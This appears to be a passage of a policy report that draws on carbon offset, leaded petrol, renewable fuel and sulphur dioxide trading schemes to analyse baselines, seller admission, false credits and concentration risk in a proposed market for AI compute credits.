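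Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) draws on 163 monitoring reports. At two factories, the waste ratio fell well below the creditable limit during periods when they earned no credits, in one case to 1.1%. Most factories otherwise ran at or just above the limit, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

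These comparisons are unusually good because they compare a factory with itself. But the direct comparison of waste ratios covers only two factories. Refrigerant prices in China were also at a historic low in 2008, which might explain part of the shutdown but would not explain why so many factories kept their waste ratio just above the limit.

Small changes in the baseline were worth a lot of money. In an example from the UNFCCC, the UN body that ran the scheme, a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant. Raising its creditable waste from 1.0% to 1.2% of output gives it 23,400 more credits, worth €234,000 at €10 each. A compute regulator choosing between baselines of 30% and 31% would face similar pressure from labs.

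### The case that the errors cancelled out

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that critics counted the errors that gave factories too many credits but not those that gave them too few. Demand for refrigerant was growing, so factories would probably have produced more waste gas each year without the scheme. Because their baselines stayed fixed, they earned no credits for some of the gas they destroyed. A panel advising the UNFCCC had also noticed that some factories were destroying more gas than they could claim credits for, though it warned that credited factories might be taking business from newer, cleaner ones.

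Munnings and colleagues studied 12 factories, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. In their middle estimate, the factories received credits for destroying 41,527 tonnes of waste gas. About 5,900 tonnes of that would not have existed without the scheme, but the factories also destroyed about 5,900 tonnes without credit. These two amounts roughly cancel out, so the scheme had almost no net effect on emissions after counting the extra emissions that the credits allowed buyers.

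The middle estimate depends on a guess about how fast waste would have grown. The same calculation gives about 118 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent if growth is lower, and a reduction of 503 million tonnes if it is higher. The paper makes a good case against assuming that every generous rule raised total emissions, but the wide range shows that what would have happened otherwise is very uncertain.

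A fixed baseline may not offer the same protection for compute, although labs' research is growing even faster. The factories were willing to destroy some waste without credit because it cost them so little. If a lab would have grown from 60 units of R&D to 240, a baseline of 60 would require it to give up 180 units before earning its first credit. It would stay out unless the law forced it to take part. Munnings and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to sellers with higher costs.

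### A regulator that knows the truth and pays anyway

Better information wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's paper with the same main title, Calel (2011) uses a simple game to argue that a regulator may issue credits even when it knows they are undeserved.

Suppose a company outside the cap can earn $10 million by serving customers, or $6 million from a research project that uses 20 units of compute. Without credits, it would serve customers. But if credits were available, it could start the project, spend $3 million to cut the compute from 20 units to 5, and ask for 15 credits worth $1 million each. It would then make $18 million.

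The regulator would like to announce that it won't issue credits. But once the project is under way, the regulator has to choose between 20 units of research without credits and 5 units with them. It prefers 5, so it issues the credits. The company expects this and starts the project. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the company never gains by backing down.

Calel's regulator counts the seller's emissions but not the extra emissions that the credits allow a buyer. If the regulator in the compute example counted the buyer's 15 extra units, it would get 20 units of research whether or not it granted the credits, and would have no reason to give in. The game therefore fits a regulator that wants to show results from individual projects better than one that is responsible for the total.

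The remedy is to make the refusal believable. Calel wants the regulator to be able to commit to withholding credits, or else a fund to pay for such cuts directly. For compute, a law could bar credits for any research project begun after a certain date, which would leave the regulator no discretion.

### What happened to most offset credits

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects, which had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They included only randomised trials and studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project. For each project they estimated:

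share of credits that were real = A × I / C

One study assessed emissions credits using the actual reduction in emissions, the number of credits issued, and each project's additionality, which ranges from 0 for a project that would have happened anyway to 1 for one that wouldn't. It concluded that 812 million of the credits probably did not represent real reductions.

| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real | Main problem |
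|---|---|---|
| Wind farms in China | 0% | Developers would probably have built them anyway |
| Forest management in the US | 0% | Owners who already logged less could join and earn credits |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Projects overstated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | Factories made more waste once it earned credits |
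| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | Factories made more waste, but by a smaller margin |

The zeros mean the studies found no statistically significant reduction, though some reduction may have occurred. The 68% comes from only a handful of factories. The studies also left out some ways credits can fail, such as a fire destroying a protected forest, so the true shares may be lower.

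HFC-23 projects have the worst reputation of the group but the highest score. Without credits, the factories would have released the gas, and the dispute is about how much of it they would have made. A meter can record a wind farm's output almost perfectly, but this doesn't help if the developer would have built the farm anyway. Like cheap renewable energy certificates, carbon credits usually brought in too little money to determine whether a wind farm was built. One of the studies looked at 472 wind farms in India that had received credits and, for about half of them, found wind farms that were less attractive investments but that developers had built without credits.

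Like these wind farms, a lab that moves chips from R&D to paying customers has a good commercial reason to do so even without credits. Moving chips to safety research that brings in no money is closer to burning HFC-23, and is more likely to be additional. Even with a perfect audit of GPU-hours, the regulator can't tell whether credits caused the move.

The American forest projects show how a benchmark can fail when joining is voluntary. Their baseline was often the average carbon in similar forests nearby, so owners who had logged less than average for decades could earn credits without changing anything. Suppose three labs with 100 units of compute each put 20, 40 and 60 units into R&D, and the benchmark is 40. If they can choose whether to join, the first lab joins and earns 20 credits for carrying on as before, while the third stays out. If all three have to take part, the third lab needs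 those 20 credits to keep using 60 units, and the labs together can use no more than 120 units for R&D.

### Whether stricter rules have fixed the problem

Defenders of offsets argue that these failures belong mostly to older methods, and the same evidence partly supports them. Probst and colleagues found that the cookstove method with the lowest risk of excess credits measures stove or fuel use directly, while the others rely on occasional surveys. A newer CDM method for nitric acid plants probably awards fewer credits than the plants' emission cuts justify. Verra and the Gold Standard, which set rules for private carbon credits, no longer accept wind farms in most countries.

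The rules for HFC-23 changed too. According to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues*, the CDM's board suspended the old method in 2010 after a review confirmed major loopholes, and the EU barred these credits from its carbon market from 2013. The revised method limited credits to waste equal to 1% of output, but most of the factories never used it because demand for their credits had already disappeared.

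Stricter methods can produce better credits, but they don't fix those already sold, and sellers may look for a scheme with looser rules. The Global Carbon Council, a newer crediting body, still accepted wind farms when Probst and colleagues were writing. A compute regulator would have a similar problem if labs could choose between registers with different baselines.

Toetzke, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, would limit carbon credits to projects that are difficult to finance in any other way (TUM, 2024). He expects this to raise the price of credits and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions. A similar rule for compute credits would probably exclude most moves from R&D to customer work and leave a much smaller market.

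### Testing the remedies on two labs

The remedies differ in how well they distinguish a lab that games its baseline from one that makes a real cut. In this example, the gaming lab uses 60, 60 and 70 units for R&D in the three years before the scheme, then returns to 60. The honest lab uses 60 units in each of those years, then cuts to 50.

| Rule | Credits for gaming lab | Credits for honest lab |
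|---|---|---|
| Baseline is last year's use | 10 | 10 |
| Baseline is the last year before the scheme's announcement | 0 | 10 |
| Baseline is a three-year average | 3.3 | 10 |
| Baseline is the average of other similar labs, here 58 | 0 | 8 |
| Baseline is 10% below last year's use | 3 | 4 |
| Baseline is last year's use, but each credit covers only 0.8 units | 8 | 8 |

An early baseline date works best here. Munnings and colleagues draw the same lesson from the HFC-23 factories, which could still raise their baselines after the announcement. But a lab may not have classified its compute in earlier years, so auditors would have to reconstruct the figures from old logs. Public disclosures made before any law would help, but labs may already suspect that a regulator will use them, which would give them a reason to report a high share of R&D now. Public pressure may push them the other way.

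Multi-year averages reduce the effect of one unusual year, whether the cause is gaming or a chip shortage, but they work badly for labs that are growing quickly. If a lab's annual R&D compute went from 15 units to 60 and then 240, the average would be 105, less than half of its latest use. Averaging the share of compute that goes to R&D would avoid this, but the baseline would then grow with the lab.

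A benchmark works better if the regulator leaves each lab out of its own average. With five similar labs in a simple average, a lab that adds 10 units of R&D raises its own baseline by 2. If the regulator averages only the other four, the lab's extra R&D doesn't change its baseline. With so few labs, though, they could still raise their baselines by agreeing to increase R&D together.

Discounts do the least to separate the two labs, and they can drive out the honest one. Suppose credits sell for $5 and the honest lab gives up research worth $4.50 for each unit it cuts. If each credit covers only 0.8 units, buyers will pay about $4 for it, so the honest lab stops selling. The gaming lab gives up nothing, so it keeps selling. If credits were as poor as those Probst and colleagues studied, a large enough discount to correct for their quality would leave each one covering about a sixth of a unit,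 and hardly any genuine seller would remain.

Setting the baseline below expected use has a similar drawback, since the honest lab earns no credits for 6 of the 10 units it cuts. Munnings and colleagues still recommend considering both approaches for HFC-23, where cuts cost so little that factories would make them even with fewer credits. Combining an early baseline date with a benchmark would suit compute better, because neither denies many credits to a lab that makes a real cut.

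### Who gets the first allowances

Under a cap with allowances, the regulator doesn't have to judge whether each cut would have happened anyway, but it still has to decide who gets the allowances at the start. Giving them out free amounts to setting a baseline for every lab. A lab that receives more than it would have used can sell the rest without cutting its compute use.

Suppose a regulator has 112 allowances to divide among three labs, and each allowance permits one unit of capabilities R&D. The first lab, the incumbent, has used most of its compute to serve customers but also has a large research programme. The second, the careful lab, is the same size as the incumbent and cut its R&D before the law required it to. The third, the newcomer, is building its first data centre.

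| Lab | Total compute | Past R&D | Allowances by past use | Allowances by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 200 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Careful lab | 200 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Newcomer | 48 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Grandfathering allocates allowances by past use. Bornstein and Bedi give a company's allocation as A = γ × H, where H is its past use and γ is a fraction that falls over time. If γ is 0.8 and an allowance is worth $2 million, the incumbent receives $160 million in free allowances. The careful lab would have to spend $16 million to continue its current 40 units of research, and the newcomer would have to buy every allowance it needs, probably from its rivals.

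Incumbents are likely to support grandfathering, which can help a government pass the law. But it rewards the labs that did the most research, and it gives all labs a reason to do more before the base year ends, since 10 extra units in that year bring 8 more allowances. If the regulator keeps moving the base year forward, a lab that uses an allowance this year gets 0.8 of one back next year, which cancels most of the incentive to cut. Bornstein and Bedi also cite research that finds grandfathering less effective than benchmarks at encouraging investment in efficient technology.

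The benchmark in the table gives each lab allowances for 25% of its total compute. The careful lab now has 10 to sell, and the incumbent has to cut its R&D in half or buy more. The newcomer gets some allowances, but only enough for 12 units of research unless it buys more. A lab can still increase its allocation by adding chips, because it gets one more allowance for every four units of new compute. If the total number of allowances stays at 112, the regulator has to lower everyone's percentage as the labs grow.

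If the regulator auctions the allowances, it doesn't need a baseline for any lab. All three labs bid for the same 112 allowances, and at $2 million each the government receives $224 million. The careful lab loses nothing for having cut early, and the newcomer pays the same price as the incumbent. But the newcomer has to pay before it has a model to sell, so an auction can shut out a promising startup that is short of cash. The regulator could let small labs pay in instalments, or set aside some allowances for them.

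Bornstein and Bedi's worry that an auction would drive companies abroad is fair if one country acts alone, but free allowances don't necessarily make AI services cheaper for customers. A lab that could sell an allowance for $2 million gives up that money by using the allowance, even if it got it free, and will try to recover the loss through its prices. Power companies in the EU's carbon market raised electricity prices for this reason and kept the gain. Since 2013, most of them have had to buy their allowances at auction.

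A government could also start with mostly free allowances and auction a larger share each year. Labs would have time to adjust, and old records of compute use would matter less over time. The government would have to put the timetable into law at the beginning, because the labs that receive the most free allowances would gain the most from delaying it.

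## Who should be allowed to sell

A regulator has to decide which companies can take part, whether it issues credits or allowances. Each company brings its own surplus or shortfall, so admitting one can loosen or tighten the limit on research even if the official target stays the same.

### How a 70% floor can become 25%

Suppose frontier labs hold 40 units of compute and hosts hold 60. Hosts are cloud firms that run finished models for customers and train none of their own, so all 60 of their units count as external inference. The law requires every firm to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference.

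If hosts can't sell credits, the labs have to use 28 of their 40 units to serve customers, which leaves 12 for everything else. Hosts need only 42 units to meet their own floor, so they have 18 credits to spare. If they can sell them, the labs buy all 18 and comply with just 10 units of their own inference, or 25% of their compute. That leaves the labs 30 units for other uses, mainly capabilities R&D, which is two and a half times as much as before. The industry still meets the 70% floor exactly.

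If labs hold a share s of all the compute in the scheme, and everyone else only serves customers, a floor of f falls for the labs to:

labs' real floor = 1 − (1 − f) / s, or zero if that is negative

With a 70% floor, the labs' real floor reaches zero once their share drops to 30%. They could then stop serving customers altogether and still comply.

A cap has the same weakness. Under a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, the hosts could sell 9 credits for research they never planned to do. The labs could add these to the 6 units they are already allowed and use 15 of their 40 units, or 37.5%, for R&D.

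In both cases the hosts report their compute honestly, but the target they share with the labs is far too easy for hosts. A regulator could raise the floor to 88% for everyone, which would cut the hosts' surplus to 7.2 credits and make the labs do 28 units of inference again. But that would be hard on cloud firms whose customers rent chips for training. A separate 100% floor for pure hosts would be a neater solution.

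### How much compute the labs really hold

A 40% share for the labs is realistic. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the frontier labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. An American scheme would leave out foreign compute, so the labs would probably have a larger share of the compute it covered.

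The assumption that all the other chips serve customers is less realistic. Some belong to smaller developers that train their own models, and others run systems for biology, robotics or video. The table shows how the labs' real floor, under an official floor of 70%, depends on how much of the other companies' compute counts as external inference.

| Labs' share of compute | 100% of other compute counts | 90% counts | 80% counts |
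|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 23% | 47% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 63% | 65% | 68% |

A lot depends on the definition of external inference. The models that choose posts for Instagram are finished models running for people outside the company. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to recommender systems like these. If the regulator counted them as external inference, Meta could meet much of its floor with work it was already doing.

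Google and Meta could therefore benefit without buying any credits. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, with 45 at its frontier lab and 55 serving cloud customers and recommending videos. If all 55 count as inference, the company can reach 70% by moving 15 of the lab's units, a third of its compute, to inference. An independent lab would have to use 70% of its compute for inference. The regulator should therefore set a separate floor for the frontier lab. It should also keep the targets separate after a merger, so that a lab that can't buy a host's credits doesn't get the same benefit by acquiring the host.

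The problem may shrink as the labs grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At 80%, credits from pure hosts would lower the labs' floor only from 70% to 63%. But if a scheme began now, outside credits could do the most damage in its early years.

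### The case for and against each seller

The labs are the most natural sellers. They do the research that the scheme is meant to limit, and a lab that gives up R&D may free chips that could have trained a frontier model. But there are only a few labs, and if all of them start above a 15% cap, nobody will have credits to sell until one lab cuts its research further than the law requires. Trading would be slow in the first year, but the credits would come from real cuts.

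Hosts can argue that they already do what an inference floor is meant to encourage, and that income from credits would help them cut prices and serve more people. The objection is that they have no research to give up. They are also hard to tell apart from labs. Epoch AI reports that xAI, which develops frontier models, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The regulator should assign rented chips to the account of the company that decides how they are used. Otherwise xAI could claim to be serving a customer while Anthropic used the chips for research.

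Cloud firms also run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting the inference Microsoft runs with OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%. OpenAI shares the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Either company could reasonably claim this inference, but the register must count it only once.

Universities would often buy credits. Under a 70% floor, a university that used all its chips for research would need 0.7 credits for every unit of compute, so a government would probably exempt it. Exempt universities shouldn't be allowed to sell credits, because they have no target to exceed.

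Bornstein and Bedi make the strongest case for letting small companies sell. They argue that selling surplus allowances could keep an efficient startup in business while it invests in chips and competes with larger firms. But an inference floor, like their own formula, would leave a startup with less to sell if it learned to serve the same customers with less computation.

Audits could also use up much of the income from credits. A company that used a million GPU-hours a year for customers would earn 300,000 credits, worth $600,000 at $2 each. A company a tenth of that size would earn $60,000, which might not cover the audit.

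If the regulator counted every chip a company had bought, owners of idle chips could earn credits under a cap. By the end of 2025, companies had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Allowing three months for installation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. If the other 4 million counted for a whole year under a 15% cap, their owners could sell about 5.3 billion credits. OpenAI's cap, based on its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would be about 2.2 billion GPU-hours. An owner that switched off a working research cluster would have a better claim to credits than one that had not yet installed its chips.

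Letting foreign companies sell credits would bring more companies under audit, and a cut in dangerous research is useful wherever it happens. But the regulator might have no right to inspect a foreign data centre, and a foreign government could set its companies lenient targets to help them sell credits. Existing schemes don't always treat foreign and domestic supply equally. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to restrict credits for imported renewable fuel from about 2028, according to the trade association Energy Marketers of America.

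Financial traders have no research compute, so the only question is whether they may buy and resell credits that others have earned. Traders could let a startup that needs cash in June sell its credits then, instead of waiting for a lab to need them in December. But they can also take much of the money meant for the seller. *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (Aldrich and Koerner, 2012) describes how Slovakia sold 15 million emissions allowances to a newly created company called Interblue for €5.05 each. Interblue resold them for €8 or more each, a difference of at least €44 million. Worries about such resales and the secrecy of private deals led Ukraine to cancel sales of 100 million and 50 million allowances to two other intermediaries.

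### Keeping compute inside the rules

A market with few sellers could push some work to places the regulator can't see. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models a related choice, in which organisations and individuals decide, partly by comparing costs, whether to get access to AI through channels that society can monitor or channels it can't. A policy that changes those costs may steer people as intended, have little effect, or backfire and speed up the uncontrolled spread of AI. The model covers AI adoption, but the same reasoning applies to a company deciding where to train a model.

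Suppose a startup rents chips for $3 an hour to train a model. The cloud firm counts the work against its own floor and passes on the cost of the credits. Each hour of training needs 0.7 credits, so at $2 a credit the hourly price rises to $4.40. A cloud firm outside the scheme charges $4, and the startup moves there. If cloud firms could sell credits and the credit price fell to $1, training inside the scheme would cost $3.70 an hour and the startup would stay. But cheaper credits would also make research cheaper for every frontier lab.

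Hosts have a similar choice. At $2 a credit, a host would earn 60 cents for each hour of inference, which might persuade it to accept an audit. If it couldn't sell, it would pay for the audit and get nothing back, so it might move abroad. A government could instead pay hosts a small fee for reporting, or require reports from anyone who buys advanced chips. Either policy would let the regulator see what hosts were doing without giving labs 18 extra units for research.

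### Service stations that counted as refineries

The American phase-out of leaded petrol shows the benefits and dangers of open admission. Refineries added lead to raise octane cheaply, but it damaged children's brains. From late 1982 the EPA limited leaded petrol to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and let refineries that used less sell the difference. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

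The EPA defined a refinery broadly, apparently to close loopholes, and put few limits on who could trade. This allowed alcohol blenders, mostly large service stations, to trade. They bought leaded petrol and mixed in lead-free alcohol, which increased the number of gallons without adding lead.

For example, a station might buy 900,000 gallons of gasoline with 1.1 grams of lead in each and add 100,000 gallons of alcohol. The standard allows 1.1 million grams of lead in the resulting million gallons, but the blend contains only 990,000, so the station can sell credits for the other 110,000. At 2 to 5 cents a gram, the typical price after banking began in 1985, the credits would bring in $2,200 to $5,500.

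The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries. By the start of 1985, 300 blenders were also reporting trades, and within a year that number had doubled. Their reports contained so many errors that the EPA's computer system couldn't process them properly, so staff had to check them by hand. Some refineries and blenders claimed credits for fuel they had never made. Before the EPA caught them, companies could sell false credits several times over, and some might disappear.

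The EPA had planned to police a few large refiners, but most violations came from many small ones. Through 1986, it issued 71 notices of violation with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. In 1987, after it had begun auditing suspect companies, it issued 17 more, with proposed penalties of more than $54 million. Newell and Rogers suggest that it could have avoided much of this trouble by admitting only traditional refiners or by giving each participant a fixed allocation.

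But they also say the blenders found what was apparently a cheap way to reduce lead, which a narrower market might have missed. The blenders had to add alcohol to earn their credits, whereas the hosts in the compute example would earn 18 credits without doing anything new. A compute regulator should let in newcomers that find cheaper ways to cut research, but only once it has enough auditors.

### Fuel that nobody made

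The US market for renewable fuel credits shows how false credits can hurt honest small sellers. The law requires refiners and importers to supply set amounts of renewable fuel. Each batch comes with Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs), and a refiner can comply by buying RINs without the fuel.

Prosecutors accused the owner of Clean Green Fuel, a Maryland company, of selling more than 32 million false RINs. According to JD Supra, the EPA found that the company hadn't produced the biodiesel those RINs were supposed to represent, and 24 companies had used them to comply. *EPA Issues Final RIN Quality Assurance Program*, from the truck stop association NATSO, reports a total of more than 140 million false RINs across several frauds. The EPA fined 30 companies that had bought false RINs from under $500 to $350,000, according to NATSO.

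EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) reports that some refiners then began to buy only from producers they trusted, while others sent their own inspectors to the plants, because the "buyer beware" rule made refiners responsible for checking the RINs they used. Inspecting every small producer was too much work, so some of the smallest had trouble selling at all. Open admission did little to help them once buyers stopped trusting producers they didn't know.

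The EPA responded with voluntary audits by independent firms. It first proposed a strict option that would make auditors replace false RINs if the producer didn't, up to 2% of the RINs they had verified over five years. Auditors found it expensive to get the financial backing for this, and small producers feared they couldn't afford the fees. By February 2014, auditors had provisionally verified or were still checking nearly 480 million RINs, fewer than 20% of them under this option. The EPA dropped the option from 2015.

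Under the version the EPA kept, the producer is responsible first for replacing false RINs. If the producer doesn't replace them, a refiner that has used them must. A refiner that bought audited RINs in good faith can avoid civil penalties if it had no financial interest in the producer and the EPA hears of the problem within five business days.

The EPA says that third parties audit only about 8% of RINs under the programme. Fraud also continued, and EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* describes a 2016 case in which the agency accused Montgomery Recycling of creating more than 12.5 million RINs without making any qualifying fuel. Voluntary audits would probably do even less for compute, because a buyer can't check it with a site visit.

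### Russia, Ukraine and a target they had already beaten

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries received one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they could emit from 2008 to 2012. Most targets used 1990 as the base year. Russian industry collapsed along with the Soviet Union soon after that year, and by 2007 Russia's emissions were 34% below their 1990 level, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2017). Russia only had to keep its emissions no higher than the 1990 level, so it had a huge surplus of allowances that had nothing to do with climate policy.

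Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* estimates all countries' surpluses at more than 13 billion tonnes, including 5.8 billion for Russia and 2.6 billion for Ukraine. Aldrich and Koerner put the surplus at about 6% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, compared with the average cut of 5.2% that those countries had to make. Like the hosts' 18 credits, the spare allowances could have replaced much or all of the cuts that the target was meant to require.

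Countries sold few of these allowances directly, and Russia hadn't sold any by early 2012. Buyers risked criticism for using what critics called "hot air". Far more units reached the market through Joint Implementation, which let countries with targets issue credits for projects that cut emissions.

Joint Implementation sensibly required a country to cancel one of its own allowances for every project credit it issued. If a country with a tight target approved a false saving, it would have to make a real cut somewhere else. But Russia and Ukraine had more allowances than they needed, so they could approve false savings without making real cuts.

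*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) found that countries with a significant surplus had issued about 95% of the almost 872 million credits. About three quarters of all the credits probably didn't represent additional cuts, and using them may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. That estimate relies partly on the researchers' own judgement of 60 sampled projects, based on limited public information.

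Some of the claims were plainly implausible. A group of Ukrainian projects received 26% of all credits. They were credited with preventing fires in heaps of coal waste, mostly by extracting the remaining coal, and together they implicitly claimed to have produced about 30% of Ukraine's coal. The projects chose and paid their own auditors, who often missed obvious mistakes. Under the track that issued 97% of credits, no international body punished auditors for poor work.

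Differences in credit quality between countries support the case for tight targets. Kollmuss and colleagues rated 97% of Germany's credits as high quality, but had serious concerns about more than 80% of those from Russia and Ukraine. Poland also had a large surplus, yet 70% of its credits were rated high quality. A surplus removes a seller's reason to be honest, but other rules and better oversight can still improve credit quality.

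In 2013, the EU barred Russian and Ukrainian credits that hadn't gone through further checks. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the ban came too late to stop hundreds of millions of units. At talks in Doha, countries agreed on a rule to prevent weak targets from creating new surpluses, over the objections of Russia and Ukraine.

One defence of the original deal is that the surplus was needed to bring Russia in. Aldrich and Koerner say that Russia's decision to join depended on the 1990 base year, and that negotiators knew this base year would produce a surplus. On this view, other countries should have accounted for the surplus when they set the total. A government might likewise give hosts spare credits to win their support for a compute law. It would then have to raise the floor for everyone else, or the labs would use those credits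 to do more research.

### Rules for admission

The Kyoto case shows that a seller needs a target it wouldn't already beat by carrying on as before. For a cloud firm, the regulator could set the floor at the share of its compute that served customers before the scheme was announced. A firm that used 80% of its compute for customers would have to go above 80% to earn credits. A pure host would have a floor of 100% and could never earn any, but it would still have to report its compute and would need credits if it began training models.

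Sellers also need an audit of all their compute, including any they rent. The regulator should be able to suspend auditors who do poor work. Nobody did this under most of Joint Implementation. To avoid repeating the problem with the 600 blenders, the regulator could admit frontier labs first, then large cloud firms, and smaller companies once the auditors could handle the reports.

Finally, sellers have to be able to pay to replace false credits. Suppose a cloud firm sells 18 million credits at $2 each and earns $36 million. An audit later finds that 6 million were false, and by then replacements cost $3 each, so the firm owes $18 million. If the regulator had held half the sale income until the audit was final, it would have enough to buy the replacements. Small firms might struggle to wait for the money, so they could buy insurance instead.

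These rules would treat the candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Could it earn credits? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Yes | A separate target from any parent company |
| Cloud firm with some training customers | Yes | A floor no lower than its earlier share of inference |
| Pure host | No | A 100% floor and regular reports |
| University or small developer | Only if it joins fully | The same audits and a target based on past use |
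| Owner of uninstalled chips | No | The chips count only once they run |
| Foreign firm | Only through a linked scheme | An equally tight target and full access for auditors |
| Financial trader | No, but it could resell them | A named account and published prices |

The drawback of these rules is a smaller market, especially at first. Some companies that could have cut research cheaply may stay out because the audit costs too much.

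### Who bears the loss when a credit is false

Suppose Lab B buys 20 credits and uses them to meet its floor, and an auditor later finds that 6 were false. Unless someone replaces them, the industry will have done 6 units less external inference than the law required. The seller should be the first party responsible for replacing them because it has the logs and received the money. Its held-back income or insurance would pay for the replacements.

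But sellers can go bankrupt or disappear. If the security covers only 4 of the 6 credits, the regulator has to find the other 2. Refiners told the EPA that they should never have to replace RINs that were false because of someone else's misconduct. The EPA disagreed, partly because buyers who might have to replace false credits have a reason to check how good the auditors are.

That reasoning partly applies to compute. Lab B can't inspect a rival's research logs, and the rival has good reason not to let it. If B risked a large fine for every false credit, it would probably buy only from big, familiar companies, as refiners did. So B should have to replace the last 2 credits, but it should pay no fine if it bought audited credits in good faith and owned no part of the seller. It could buy replacements or move 2 units of its own compute from research to customers.

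The company that earned the credits should stay responsible for them, however many times they are resold. The EPA found it very hard to trace false credits in its lead trading program once they had been resold several times. If compute credits had serial numbers, a trader couldn't hide a bad seller by reselling its credits.

From 2014 to 2016, the EPA also let refiners leave false audited RINs unreplaced, up to 2% of their obligations, which made it less risky to buy from small, little-known producers. Under a 70% floor, the same exemption would let a lab with 100 units of compute leave up to 1.4 false credits unreplaced. The regulator could allow for this in advance by setting the floor at 71.4%.

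## Whether credits should be allowed to pile up in few hands

Even when every credit is genuine, trading can concentrate research in one lab. Suppose five labs each hold allowances for 10 units of capabilities R&D. Four of them sell half of theirs to the fifth, which can then use 30 units while the others can use 5 each. The total is still 50 units, but the largest project any lab could run has tripled.

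### When one unit can stand in for another

Montgomery's proof that trading finds the cheapest way to reach a total comes with a condition. He was writing about air pollution, where a tonne emitted upwind of a city does more harm there than a tonne emitted downwind. Let e be a factory's emissions and h the harm that each of its tonnes does:

harm = h_1 × e_1 + h_2 × e_2 + …

If factory 1 sells factory 2 the right to emit a tonne, total harm changes by h_2 − h_1, where h_1 and h_2 are the harm per tonne from each factory. A one-for-one trade therefore leaves total harm unchanged only if the two are equal. Where they differ, Montgomery proposes that firms trade licences for the pollution that reaches each place, so that an upwind factory needs more licences per tonne.

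Carbon dioxide meets the condition because a tonne does the same damage wherever a company emits it. Compute probably doesn't, partly because some labs are more careful than others. The formula also adds up each firm's harm separately, but what a GPU-hour can do depends on how many more the lab can combine with it. For example, one lab with 30 units of compute could train a model that six labs with 5 units each could not.

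Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", but he also expects trading to send scarce compute to its highest-value uses. The lab that bids the most for research compute is probably the one that expects to make the most progress with it. That is an efficient way to speed up progress, which is worrying if the aim is to slow frontier AI development.

### A faster leader or a calmer race

The case against this trade is that risk depends on the most advanced lab. If the main danger is a model that can automate AI research, the date when the first lab builds one matters more than the industry's total compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can do by 2.8 a year. At that rate, tripling the leader's compute is worth about 13 months of algorithmic progress, and halving the others' compute sets them back about 8 months. The leader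 also wastes less compute than five separate labs, which would repeat many of the same experiments. Its rivals may also catch up by imitating its models, so its advance could speed up the whole industry.

The argument for the trade is that risk rises with the number of labs racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skipping safety precautions. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. With five equal labs, any lab that stops for six months of testing falls behind the other four. After the trade, the leader is about 21 months ahead and could stop for six months without losing first place.

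| | Before trade | After trade |
|---|---|---|
| Total R&D | 50 | 50 |
| Largest lab's R&D | 10 | 30 |
| Labs with at least half the leader's R&D | 5 | 1 |
| Leader's advantage over the next lab | None | About 21 months |

Both arguments could be right, but the one about racing is less dependable. The trade certainly makes a larger project possible, but it reduces racing only if the leader spends its advantage on safety, which a credit market doesn't require. The four smaller labs might also cut more corners to catch up instead of giving up. A government that found the racing argument persuasive could let one lab exceed its share on condition that the lab paused for testing at agreed points. Without such a condition, the government should treat concentration as a risk.

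### Sulphur allowances that moved east

The American sulphur dioxide programme is an example of a regulator treating unequal units as equal. From 1995, the largest and dirtiest coal plants needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, and nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants joined in 2000. An allowance was valid anywhere in the country, but the harm from a ton depends on how many people live downwind, because sulphur dioxide turns into fine particles that damage the heart and lungs.

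Trading sulfur dioxide allowances saved money. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated that it could eventually save $700–800 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates, though utilities missed most of the possible savings in the first two years. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, studied plants' actual behavior in 2002 and found a smaller saving of somewhat over $200 million.

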